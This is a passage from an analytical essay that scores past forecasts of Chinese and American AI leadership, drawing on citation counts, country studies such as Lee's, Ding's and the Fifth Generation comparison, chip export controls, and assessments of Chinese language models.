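Extrapolating publication shares in a straight line was risky. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) found that China's share of all AI papers fell from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015, then rose to 20.6% in 2020 and 35.9% in 2025. A straight line through the 2010 and 2015 figures would have given a forecast of about 5% for 2020, far below the actual share.

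Ish and colleagues found a similar slowdown in the growth of paper counts. They estimated that Chinese output grew about 34% a year until it matched American output around 2008, and about 7.5% a year after that. They criticised the Allen Institute's analysis for not accounting for such patterns or for how research benefits the country where it takes place. Cady and Etzioni's projection held, but partly because of the five years they happened to use.

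### Scoring the three dates

Nobody can repeat their count for 2025, because a newer database, OpenAlex, has replaced the Microsoft Academic Graph. Other researchers have made similar counts, with these results:

| Count | Papers compared | When China passed the US |
|---|---|---|
| Cady and Etzioni (forecast) | top 10% | early 2020 |
| Cady and Etzioni (forecast) | top 1% | 2025 |
| CSET, 2023 or later | top 10% | 2016 |
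| Nikkei and Elsevier | top 10% | 2019 |
| CSET, 2021 | top 5% | level in 2019 |
| CSET, 2020 | top 1% | 2018 |
| CSET, 2020 | top 1%, computer vision only | 2017 |
| CSET, 2020 | top 1%, language processing only | not by 2019 |
| Stanford HAI | 100 most-cited papers | not by 2024 |

The forecast for the top 10% is *borne out*. CSET's *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* dates China's overtaking of the United States to 2016. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, working with the scientific publisher Elsevier, dated it to 2019. KrASIA's *China trounces US in AI research output and quality* reports that by 2021 China had 7,401 top-10% papers, about 70% more than the United States. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* also finds China ahead, using OpenAlex data through 2022. Like Cady and Etzioni, Poleg credited a paper to every country where an author worked.

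According to CSET, joint papers by American and Chinese researchers made up 28% of America's highly cited AI papers in 2021 and about 17% of China's. Since these are the same papers, China must have had about 65% more highly cited papers than the United States (28/17 ≈ 1.65), which is close to Nikkei's 70%.

The forecast for the top 50% is also *borne out*, but only by inference, because none of these counts uses that threshold. Murdick, Dunham and Melot (2020) noted in *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* that looser thresholds generally give China a larger share, so if China led in the top 10% by 2019, it almost certainly led in the top 50%.

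The forecast for the top 1% of papers is harder to assess. In 2019, Cady and Etzioni predicted that China would take the lead in 2025, but Murdick and colleagues at CSET found that it had already done so in 2018. Hung put China's share of high-impact papers at about 48% in 2025, against 13% to 14% for the United States, although his data for that year were provisional.

Stanford HAI's lists of each year's 100 most-cited papers are evidence against the forecast. China's count rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024 and America's fell from 64 to 46, so the United States was still ahead. But 100 papers are only about 0.04% of the 258,000 published in 2024, a much narrower group than the top 1%. Stanford HAI also lists Hong Kong separately, with 15 papers in 2024, whereas Cady and Etzioni counted Hong Kong as Chinese. If at least six of those 15 had no author from mainland China, China was ahead under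 that rule. The forecast deserves a rating of *borne out*, with less confidence than the other two.

Etzioni was less precise when he told GeekWire that China would pass America in the "highest-impact papers" within five years, meaning by March 2024. This prediction is too vague to score, because whether it came true depends on whether "highest-impact" means the top 1% of papers or the top 100.

### How the database and the country rule change the date

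Murdick and colleagues investigated why their date was seven years earlier than the Allen Institute's. Only 29% of the papers met both definitions of AI. Using institutions' actual locations instead of web addresses changed the country assigned to 10% of articles. Many papers had the same number of citations, and CSET included every paper tied at the cut-off. Switching databases moved the date by a further one to three years.

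The treatment of joint papers also affects the comparison. Murdick and colleagues left out papers with authors in both countries, whereas CSET later counted them for both. On the 2021 figures, leaving them out would raise China's lead in highly cited papers from about 65% to about 90%. China would be expected to pass the United States first in the top 10% of cited papers, then in the top 5% and last in the top 1%, but CSET's own dates are 2016 for the top 10%, 2019 for the top 5% and 2018 for the top 1%. Differences in method evidently changed the date as much as the choice of threshold did.

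Simple totals vary just as widely. Stanford HAI and Hung both used OpenAlex, yet for 2024 Stanford HAI gave China 17.8% of AI papers and Hung gave it 33.1%. Much of the difference comes from papers with no known country, which make up 39% of Stanford HAI's total. Without them, China's share would be about 29%. According to Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running*, a white paper from Shanghai institutes and a Springer Nature unit counted 273,900 Chinese AI publications in 2024. That is more than Stanford HAI counted worldwide.

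Language accounts for some of the disagreement. Stanford HAI counts only publications in English. When Ish and colleagues searched for "machine learning", they found 4,365 Chinese-affiliated articles in an English-language database and 10,733 in a Chinese one. CSET added that Chinese database to its collection for this reason, as it explains in *Counting AI Research*.

A country can also lead in the number of highly cited papers while its average paper has less influence. TechNode's *China's AI research has grown its global impact but lags US, Europe* (2019), published a month after the Allen Institute's forecast, reported that Elsevier put the United States ahead on average citations, adjusted for field. Nikkei's figures for 2021 fit both findings. About 17% of Chinese papers reached the top 10%, compared with roughly 20% of American ones, but China had more papers in the top 10% because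 it published twice as many overall. Hung instead puts China ahead on citations per paper since about 2018, but his Chinese average of about 38 citations for 2025 is hard to believe for papers published that year.

All these counts assign papers to countries by where their authors work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that researchers originally from China have contributed at least as much to top American AI research as researchers from the United States. Counting by origin would therefore have put China ahead much earlier. Cady and Etzioni warned that American obstacles to foreign students and scholars would speed up China's rise. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

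### Why the papers did not predict the models

Cady and Etzioni wrote of a "trend towards Chinese supremacy in AI research", and GeekWire reported that Chinese researchers were on course to take the lead in AI well before 2030. Neither claim follows from citation shares. By most counts, China passed the United States in highly cited papers between 2016 and 2019, yet American companies led in language models from GPT-3 onwards. Nikkei declared China the "undisputed champion" of AI papers in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared. Nikkei's ranking of companies by 2021 output put State Grid, China's electricity distributor, in the top ten.

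One reason is that the decisive work had moved into companies, which publish less of what they know. Stanford HAI counted 19 industry papers among the 100 most cited of 2022 and six among those of 2024. Yet companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on their own, while universities produced one on their own. Developers released 80 of those 95 models without their training code. Hung cites research showing that deep learning specialists and highly cited academics were the most likely to leave universities for technology companies. America's falling share of papers may therefore partly reflect the strength of its companies, and forecasters may have been wrong to read it as a sign of weakness.

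Counting also gives every paper above the threshold the same weight. Researchers worldwide published about 143,000 AI papers in 2018, so the top 1% included about 1,430. In a group like that, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer would count the same as a paper that barely qualified. A few results like the transformer can matter more to the next generation of models than thousands of sound papers on established methods.

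Total publication counts hid differences between fields. Computer vision made up about 32% of AI research and language processing only 11%, according to CSET figures relayed by the news site OODA Loop, and China was strongest in vision. Murdick and colleagues found that China had passed the United States in vision in 2017 but had not done so in language by 2019. CSET's 2021 comparison of highly cited work likewise found that China was strong in vision, surveillance and industrial uses, while the United States was strong in transformers and deep reinforcement learning, the two techniques on which reasoning models would later depend. Someone who already knew that language would become central to AI could have seen the American lead in the data for each field, but not in the published totals.

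Even these narrower counts are uncertain. CSET later found the United States ahead in highly cited research on machine learning and natural language processing from 2018 to 2022. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, using a different database and keyword searches, found China ahead in machine learning and the two countries about even in natural language processing.

Counts by organisation would not have identified DeepSeek, which was founded only in 2023. Stanford HAI's chart of the most-cited papers of 2021 to 2024 covers 15 organisations, but not DeepSeek or the American leaders OpenAI and Anthropic.

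Some people closer to the research were more careful. In August 2019, Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?*, reprinted from *Nature*, repeated the Allen Institute's forecast but added that China lagged in chips and basic AI software tools. Zheng Nanning, director of an AI institute at Xi'an Jiaotong University, expected China to need five to ten years to match American and British innovation in fundamental theory and algorithms. His forecast is *still open* until 2029, but it addressed the ability that mattered for models.

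### What the counts detected

Citation counts did capture China's rise in influential AI research, which many experts had dismissed. Cady and Etzioni wrote that people sometimes stereotyped Chinese researchers as producing only incremental work. CSET cites a 2017 McKinsey report that placed China behind the United States and Britain in fundamental research, and three researchers who wrote in 2021 that China lacked "truly original ideas". But CSET found that Chinese output in the top 5% of AI papers rose from half the American level in 2010 to parity in 2019. China's share of papers at 13 leading conferences rose from 13% to 31%, although the American share was still 51%. CSET also found that much of China's gain on the United States in highly cited AI work came from papers without foreign co-authors, so partnerships abroad do not fully explain it.

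DeepSeek's researchers came from this research base. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, by Johnston and Zegart, reports that the 31 researchers who worked on all of the company's first five papers averaged more than 1,500 citations each. Their update, published by the Hoover Institution (2026), covers 356 authors. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions. Citations gathered after DeepSeek became famous inflate the citation counts, as Johnston and Zegart acknowledge for the update's figures, but they do not affect the career histories.

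ITIF (2024), a Washington technology think tank, noted that faculty and alumni of Tsinghua University had founded four of China's leading AI start-ups, including Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai). These two companies later built some of the strongest open-weight models. In the same report, published five months before DeepSeek released R1, ITIF still described Chinese papers as having less impact than American ones.

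Citation counts were better evidence of whether China could follow closely than the composite scores that put it at about half the American level. They measured how many capable researchers a country had, which matters a great deal to a follower that can read the leader's published methods. They did not indicate which company would find the next method or whether that company would publish it.

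## Country studies and historical comparisons

Other forecasters based their arguments on a country's institutions, including how its companies compete, whom its universities attract and how its government treats new ideas. These arguments depend on a view of how AI will advance, because a country that is good at spreading a known method may be bad at finding a new one. Kai-Fu Lee, and later Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt, said openly that their forecasts depended on this, which makes them easier to test than most.

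### Lee's age of implementation

Lee (2018) argued in *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from his book *AI Superpowers*, that AI had moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. Lee, a Beijing investor who had been an AI researcher and had run Google's business in China, considered deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, the field's only true breakthrough in 60 years. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said that practitioners everywhere now knew the algorithms, so speed, execution, capital and data would decide the contest, and that China had an edge in all four.

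Lee gave rough estimates of each country's advantages in a talk about the book, transcribed as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. He estimated that the United States had ten times as many top experts, but that China had more experts who were good but not among the best. Chinese companies had three to four times as many users, and each user produced three to four times as much data, because people in China paid, ordered meals and hired bicycles by phone. Lee rounded the combined data advantage to tenfold. He said a company that wanted to improve an AI system should collect more data rather than hire "three brilliant scientists".

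Lee also said that his forecast assumed no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, that this "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead if one did come. He had seen one breakthrough in 62 years and thought another was possible within ten, but didn't say how likely it was. If the chance in any year is 1 in 62, the chance of at least one breakthrough in ten years is 1 − (61/62)^10, or about 15%. Because one event is weak evidence of a rate, a common correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. That makes the yearly chance 2 in 64 and the ten-year chance about 27%.

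The bigger problem was that Lee had missed a breakthrough. The transformer had appeared more than a year before his book came out, and by the summer of 2018 OpenAI had trained its first GPT model on unlabelled text. Lee still described deep learning as a method that needed huge amounts of labelled data and worked in one narrow field at a time. He is hardly to blame, since few people outside a handful of laboratories saw what the transformer would lead to. But a forecaster who makes everything depend on whether a breakthrough comes has to be able to recognise one, and in AI this has taken years. Lee himself told the audience that deep learning had surprised AI researchers.

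Lee also had money at stake, since his fund invested only in China and AI was its largest area. His most specific claim about timing, as reported in NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, was that China's business AI could pass America's in as few as two years. The words "could" and "as few as" make the claim too vague to score.

### Testing both branches of the forecast

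Allison and Schmidt took up Lee's distinction in August 2020, in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* They expected China to gain from implementation because it had the most data and the most people to clean it, and the United States to gain from breakthroughs because half of the world's AI stars worked for American companies and it could recruit from every country. Allison repeated the forecast in *The Great Tech Rivalry* but added hardware as a source of American advantage, which made the forecast much easier to judge correct. The 2020 version is harder to judge because it is not obvious whether implementation or breakthroughs better describes what happened.

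The rise of language models can be seen as implementation. Developers took a design that Google had published in 2017 and applied it to more and more data, which closely matches Lee's description. On that view, his forecast that China would gain the advantage was not borne out, because China's tenfold lead in payment and takeaway records was of little use for training models on text.

Suppose instead that GPT-3's ability to pick up a task from a few examples and o1's reasoning were both breakthroughs. American companies achieved both first, so the forecast for America is borne out and the forecast for China remains untested. Being first brought less advantage than Allison and Schmidt implied, however, since DeepSeek needed only about four months to respond to o1.

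I find the second reading the better one for reasoning models and the first nearly as good for the years from 2020 to 2023.

The choice between applying known AI methods and discovering new ones left out what turned out to matter most, which was spending enormous sums to scale up a known method.

Allison and Schmidt expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for a decade, and so far it has. Chips have proved to matter for AI leadership, but the forecast played no part in their judgement of who would lead, because they thought that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power".

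Lee's forecast has held up better where the method is mature and competition depends on cost. At an event covered by VentureBeat, Lee said that Chinese companies such as Unitree led the world in affordable humanoid robots because of cheap supply chains and fast production. He had described both strengths in 2018, but he did not cite data as a reason for the lead in robots.

### Ding on data and diffusion

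In a 2018 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Jeffrey Ding tested the argument that data would give China the lead in AI. He scored each country's share of the world's AI capability on four equally weighted drivers: hardware, data, research, and AI companies. The United States scored 33 and China 17. China was ahead only in data, which Ding measured by counting mobile phone users.

Ding then calculated that China would draw level only if data had over four times the weight of each of the other three drivers. That is more than 57% of the total, so data would have to count for more than everything else combined. The Center for Data Innovation's index uses quite different indicators but gives almost the same threshold, 60 points out of 100. Some people did believe data mattered this much, including Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, whom Ding cited as regarding it as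 the decisive input.

Two of Ding's other observations have held up better than his index. He wrote that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere, which fairly describes Chinese laboratories since 2023. He also noted that none of China's ten leading chip companies specialised in GPUs, and thought that catching up in hardware might take a long time, "if it happens at all". The index gave hardware the same weight as data, so its overall score, which put China at half the American level, reflected neither point.

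Ding later argued instead that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which pays off only when many industries reorganise their work around it. In his view, national power therefore depends more on diffusion, meaning how widely a country adopts a technology, than on who invents it. His main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. *China's AI Implementation Gap* attributes America's rise in those years more to the spread of machine tools through almost every branch of industry than to inventions in chemicals and electricity.

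Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a Senate committee that China was weak at adopting new technologies. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a country ranking published by the UN's intellectual property agency, into those that reflect invention and those that reflect adoption.

| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
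|---|---|---|
| Innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 |

Ding added that American firms had adopted cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate in 2018. He also counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China.

Lee and Ding agree that putting AI to work matters more than inventing it, but they reach opposite conclusions about China because they disagree about which evidence is typical. Lee pointed to mobile payments. Ding granted that China had done well in payments and high-speed rail but called them exceptions, and looked at factories, industrial software and small businesses, where adoption was slow. Ding's evidence is more relevant for a technology that is supposed to change the whole economy, but it was already old when he presented it. The cloud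 computing figures date from 2018 and those for general digital access from 2017, and none of them measures the use of language models. Ding himself decided which indicators counted as innovation and which as diffusion, and the United States also ranks 15 places lower on his diffusion list than on his innovation list.

Ding's forecast that the American lead in AI capabilities "should endure" is *borne out* so far, but this hardly supports his diffusion argument, which is about economic growth. China's productivity growth, measured across labour and capital, slowed from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it. If AI spreads through Chinese industry as poorly as Ding expects, productivity growth should stay low into the 2030s, so his main claim is *still open*.

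DeepSeek complicates Ding's view of diffusion. In a later essay, he listed the labour and usage costs of adapting large models among the obstacles to adoption in China, and cheap open-weight models reduce some of those costs. He had already acknowledged in that essay that some Chinese models were beating their strongest Western competitors on certain tests, without changing his view.

### Would censorship hold back Chinese chatbots?

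In March 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Foreign Policy's *China's Censors Are Afraid of What Chatbots Might Say* presented a simple version of the institutional argument. It argued that Chinese leaders value control of information above innovation, and that a chatbot can produce a forbidden sentence in answer to any question. Censorship might therefore "dramatically hinder the development and rollout" of language models and leave China slightly behind the West. Ding also listed political limits on speech among the reasons for a Chinese lag, which he and two co-authors estimated in 2023 at "years, not months."

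"A pace behind" is too vague to score, but development and rollout can be assessed separately. Rollout was indeed delayed. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators had approved it. The government's draft rules in April 2023 would have made developers responsible for the truthfulness of their training data, which is almost impossible to ensure for text collected from across the internet.

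Development suffered much less. Officials softened the draft rules, and the final version exempted research that a company did not offer to the public. According to Ding, Chinese laboratories released more than 100 large models in the first half of 2023. Developers also found that they could censor a finished model by training it to refuse certain questions and filtering its answers. DeepSeek's chatbot will not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but this does not impair its mathematics or programming. The argument that censorship would hold back Chinese models was reasonable for chatbots built for conversation, but it lost force as developers came to compete on code and reasoning.

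### The Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1992

Frey's comparison with Japan, the best-known historical argument against Chinese leadership, rests on an earlier American panic. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invited foreign computer scientists to Tokyo and announced that Japan would build a "fifth generation" of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors, and the fifth was meant to reason. A new institute, known as ICOT, opened in April 1982 under Kazuhiro Fuchi, with about 40 young researchers on loan from eight electronics companies and government laboratories.

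Fuchi's team expected intelligent machines to work by logic, with programmers writing down facts and rules and the computer drawing conclusions from them. Ordinary computers did this slowly, so ICOT planned to design machines with many processors working in parallel and a programming language suited to them. The target was up to a billion logical steps a second, thousands of times faster than existing machines. These computers were meant to translate documents, understand speech and answer questions as an expert would.

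American alarm peaked in 1983, when the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*. The book warned that Japan might dominate the industry on which future wealth would depend, and called for a national response. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs built from the hand-written rules of specialists, and had helped found companies that sold them. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a Strategic Computing programme that year and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. American computer companies set up a joint research centre in Texas, and Britain started its own programme.

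The Japanese engineers largely built what they had promised. By 1992, at a cost of more than 50 billion yen (roughly $400 million), they had prototypes with hundreds of processors that ran logic programs quickly, but hardly anyone wanted them. Ordinary microprocessors sold in such numbers that manufacturers could afford to improve them every year, and standard workstations soon ran the same programs fast enough. Expert systems had also disappointed their buyers by then, because hand-written rules were expensive to maintain and failed on unforeseen cases. The ministry eventually offered the project's software for free.

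Computing had moved instead towards personal computers, packaged software and networks, where American companies led. AI had started to change direction too. Lee helped change it with doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s that recognised speech using statistics learned from recordings instead of rules written by linguists.

Like the American commissioners of 2021, the alarmists of 1983 thus wrongly expected the method of their day to achieve sensible goals. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also treated a government's plan as evidence of what would happen, as many readers of China's 2017 plan did. The Fifth Generation researchers were right that AI would need massively parallel machines, but they were about 20 years early and had the wrong programs to run on them.

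The American response does not prove that the warning worked. DARPA spent much of its money on the same ideas, including expert systems and new parallel machines. American companies won mostly because many of them tried different things at once.

### Frey's comparison with Japan

*China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance*, a 2020 article by Frey and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne, opened with a 1988 meeting at which American computer scientists discussed Japan's progress. A *New York Times* reporter wrote that their belief in a wide American lead had evaporated. Japan never overtook the United States, and Frey and Osborne thought China was less likely to do so than Japan had been.

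They argued that a state can plan imitation because the goal is known, and that Japan, South Korea and the Soviet Union closed part of the gap with the leader this way. Innovation, they argued, requires people to try things their superiors think mistaken, which a government that rewards obedience discourages. They saw China's technology giants as copies of American ones, and none of the 100 most-cited patents since 2003 was Chinese.

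Frey and Osborne's conclusion has held up so far, and they were right about data when most commentators were wrong. They pointed out that data collected for one purpose seldom help with another, so surveillance footage would not help anyone discover drugs. Their forecast of AI methods was much less accurate. They expected data-hungry methods to run into diminishing returns, perhaps even another "AI winter", a period when funding dries up. They thought the winner would be the country that first taught machines to learn from few examples. OpenAI had published the GPT-3 paper three weeks before they published. Over the next few years, American companies pulled ahead by training on far more data than before, an approach Frey and Osborne had regarded as a dead end.

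Events have also weakened the argument that obedience limits China to imitation. Chinese laboratories have published new methods that American researchers use, although DeepSeek did follow OpenAI into reasoning models. Frey (2025) nevertheless returned to the comparison with Japan in *How America outcompeted Japan*, recalling American companies' retreat from memory chips and bestsellers about Japanese supremacy.

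### What one precedent can support

Japanese companies took most of the memory chip market in the 1980s, so the alarmists were right about an established product that rewarded careful manufacturing, but wrong about new kinds of computers. The Japanese case therefore fits Lee's distinction between implementation and discovery fairly well, and it supports the claim that a strong follower may overtake the leader in a mature technology and still miss the next one.

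Historical comparisons cannot establish the probability that a challenger will succeed. Under Laplace's rule, a record of one failed challenger, Japan, still leaves a 1 in 3 chance that the next will succeed. Adding Ding's case, in which the United States overtook Britain, raises the figure to 1 in 2. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which cases forecasters include, and it also assumes that the cases are alike. China has some advantages over 1980s Japan. It has about ten times the population and a much larger pool of researchers, and its leading AI developers are private companies following several approaches, while Japan followed one chosen by a ministry. But Japan was an American ally and could buy whatever chips it liked, which China cannot do.

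The Fifth Generation project is most safely used as a warning about method. Officials, foreign experts and investors all took a rival's ten-year plan seriously, but it failed because its designers chose which kind of AI to build before anyone knew which kind would work.

### Schmidt's changing judgements

Schmidt has judged the gap in public more often than anyone else, and he has changed his mind several times. The forecast in his essay with Allison had already appeared in late 2019, in The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* Allison signed that version alone and thanked a technology leader who wanted to stay anonymous, almost certainly Schmidt. Both versions gave the United States a narrow lead for "the next five years", after which China would quickly pass it. Republishing the essay moved the deadline from late 2024 to August 2025 without comment. The United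 States still led on both dates, so that part of the forecast is *borne out*. China had not passed the United States by December 2026, but "quickly" has no date, so the other part is *still open*.

| Date | Schmidt's judgement | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | America ahead; "same level, possibly" in five years | AlphaGo's victory in China; the State Council plan |
| August 2020 | narrow American lead for five years, then China passes | boom in Chinese payments and face recognition |
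| September 2022 | "a small lead", in the study by the group he chaired | two years of American language models, before ChatGPT |
| October 2023 | America leads | ChatGPT and GPT-4; controls on chip sales |
| November 2024 | America is falling behind | Chinese models at the top of some rankings |

The Harvard Crimson reported the last two judgements, and the 2024 remarks came from a forum that Allison moderated. Schmidt told Allison that his next book would need a chapter on "how we screwed up in this area". Schmidt's assessment went from a comfortable lead to defeat in 13 months, but the gap that Epoch AI measured never reversed in those two years.

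He had a point about direction, because DeepSeek nearly drew level on Arena three months later. But his judgements mostly followed the latest news, and forecasts that change with each new release give policymakers little warning of the next one. His explanation in 2024 was also doubtful. He said that experts had expected to hold China back by limiting hardware, that "it worked for a while", and that Chinese companies had now matched American hardware with powerful chips of their own. Six months later, by Epoch's estimate, American AI clusters still had about five times the performance of Chinese ones.

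## Assessments based on chips and on the models themselves

The limits on hardware that Schmidt said had "worked for a while" rested on a forecast. Analysts had argued since 2019 that China could not keep up in AI without advanced chips and could not make them alone. They identified chips as the scarce resource three years before ChatGPT, when most assessors were still counting users and papers. But they estimated how many good chips China could get without considering how much a developer could do with each one, and DeepSeek later got far more out of its chips than they had allowed for.

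### Lithography as the chokepoint

The most specific chip forecasts are in a CSET brief by Khan (2019), *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*. Factories print circuits onto silicon with light, a step called photolithography, and label each generation of chips by a length in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means more circuits in the same space and less energy per calculation. Factories typically made the best AI chips at 16 nm or smaller. Only ASML of the Netherlands sold the machines that print the finest patterns, which use extreme ultraviolet light and cost more than $100 million each. ASML's only competitor for the next best machines, which cover 45 nm down to 7 nm, was Nikon of Japan.

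Khan thought China would "very likely" fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within ten years. He also forecast that if the United States, the Netherlands and Japan withheld their equipment, Chinese factories, which had reached 14 nm, would eventually make nothing finer than 90 nm. This would be costly because, according to CSET's *AI Chips*, running the same AI on older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more.

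Thirteen months later, Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, estimated that China's small 14 nm output was three generations and six years behind the best factories. He now thought that China could reach the state of the art "with concerted efforts". He advised withholding the machines but continuing to sell chips to Chinese companies for peaceful commercial uses, because China's dependence on imported chips would give the United States and its allies leverage.

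### From two generations ahead to the October 2022 controls

The NSCAI had wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead in chipmaking. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, dropped that goal in a September 2022 speech to the Special Competitive Studies Project's summit. He said that staying "only a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). The new goal was harder to fail than the old one, which anyone could check, because nobody can show that a lead is smaller than it could have been.

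Three weeks later, on 7 October, the government announced its new controls. Gregory Allen, who had warned about China's AI strategy in 2017, analysed them in CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, which Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, supported. He described four restrictions that reinforced one another:

- **Chips.** Nobody could sell the most powerful AI chips to any buyer in China without a licence, and officials would presume against granting one.
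- **Design.** Factories anywhere that used American tools could not make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers.
- **Factories.** Chinese chipmakers lost access to advanced American manufacturing equipment and to the engineers who maintain it.
- **Components.** Chinese companies could not buy American parts to build such equipment themselves.

The US government went further than Khan had advised because earlier attempts to separate military buyers from commercial ones had failed. In 2015 it stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, which then bought them through shell companies.

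The chip rule covered only chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip with slower links to other chips, which it could legally sell in China until the government tightened the rule in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s.

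Allen forecast that the performance gap between Chinese and foreign chips would "grow over time", because the U.S. government intended to hold the thresholds constant while the rest of the world advanced. He also warned that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy extra chips and smuggle them home, that China was stockpiling manufacturing equipment, and that the agency enforcing the rules was underfunded. These warnings have held up better than some of the forecasts.

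| Claim | Source | Due | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| China will very likely lack a competitive photolithography industry | Khan | December 2029 | still open |
| Without allied equipment, Chinese factories will make nothing finer than 90 nm | Khan | "eventually" | still open |
| 5 nm chips require extreme ultraviolet machines | Khan | none | not borne out, if reports of Chinese production are right |
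| AI at scale needs leading-edge AI chips to be affordable | CSET | none | borne out so far |
| The gap in chip performance will grow while the thresholds stay constant | Allen | none | still open |

Two of these claims remain unresolved because their conditions were not met. Chinese factories kept the foreign machines they already owned and bought more before the rules tightened, so nobody has seen what they could make without foreign machines. The thresholds also changed. Washington tightened them in 2023, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

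Still, the 90 nm figure was a very poor guide to the 2020s. An essay on The Republic of Agora (2025) relays reports that Huawei and SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, had made a 5 nm chip with older equipment, very inefficiently and at great cost. Khan had the economics roughly right, since a factory that wastes much of its output cannot easily supply a whole industry. But he treated the missing machine as a physical barrier, when its absence mainly raised costs that a government could choose to cover.

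### The 2023 studies of Chinese models

Other researchers studied Chinese models instead of chip supply. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) surveyed 26 large models from 2020 to 2022, recorded their size, hardware and test results, and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories. They concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" Western ones, a claim too vague to score.

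In October 2021 the Chinese company Inspur trained a model with slightly more compute than GPT-3, 17 months after OpenAI had announced GPT-3. By then American companies were moving on to larger training runs. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, so matching GPT-3 showed little about how close Inspur was to the frontier.

Ding and Xiao also found that some Chinese developers had stopped training models early. Huawei's team stopped training its largest PanGu model after using about a fifth of GPT-3's compute, although the model had more parameters. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but stopped after 35. Both stopped in 2021, when Chinese buyers could still get the best Nvidia chips, so later export controls cannot explain it. Ding offered a better explanation in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the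 magazine *Asterisk*. He argued that Chinese company laboratories had to meet commercial targets, which left them less freedom to experiment than OpenAI or DeepMind. DeepSeek did not have this constraint because it belonged to a profitable hedge fund whose founder wanted to do research.

The best-known estimate of the lag came in June 2023 from *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023). Chinese researchers had told Toner and colleagues that Chinese language models were "at least two or three years behind" American ones, and perhaps further. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* attributed the lag partly to Chinese laboratories mostly reproducing and adjusting foreign research, "like a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream". It also cited their dependence on Nvidia. Of the models it examined, 17 had been trained on Nvidia chips and three on Chinese chips.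 Censorship and regulation were further obstacles.

The estimate was too high. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so a lag of at least two years would have meant that no Chinese model matched it before March 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and it scored about as well as GPT-4o, a newer and stronger model than GPT-4. The longest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months.

The interviewees may have been describing the past. If the best Chinese model of mid-2023 resembled GPT-3, then China had reached a point that America had passed three years earlier. That is a reasonable measure of the past gap but a poor forecast of how long the next step will take, because a follower can move faster than the leader did. Ding himself gave a shorter figure in the Asterisk interview, published the same month, saying that Chinese laboratories had matched GPT-3 about one and a half to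 two years after its release.

Toner and colleagues' main point, that China was not about to overtake the United States, is *borne out* so far. They wanted Americans to stop using fear of China as a reason to avoid regulating AI, and that argument required only that China be behind, even if not by years. Their claim that Chinese progress would slow if foreign research slowed is *still open*, since foreign research has not slowed.

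Some of their reasons have held up better than others. Regulation delayed the first public chatbots, but MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble* reports that the list of approved models later grew from eight in August 2023 to 117. Ding had noticed that none of the 26 models were trained with human feedback, the technique that turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT, and suspected that it required know-how that papers did not include. Chinese developers soon used it routinely. He also said that open-source methods, which spread technology quickly, were unavailable to Chinese companies "right now", but within two years Chinese companies were the main publishers of open-weight models. Sullivan later wrote that American policy had long treated China as a copycat and assumed that the American lead would last.

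### How DeepSeek cut the cost of V2 and V3

DeepSeek reduced its costs in several ways. It introduced mixture of experts and compressed attention memory in V2 in May 2024, and added low-precision training in V3 that December.

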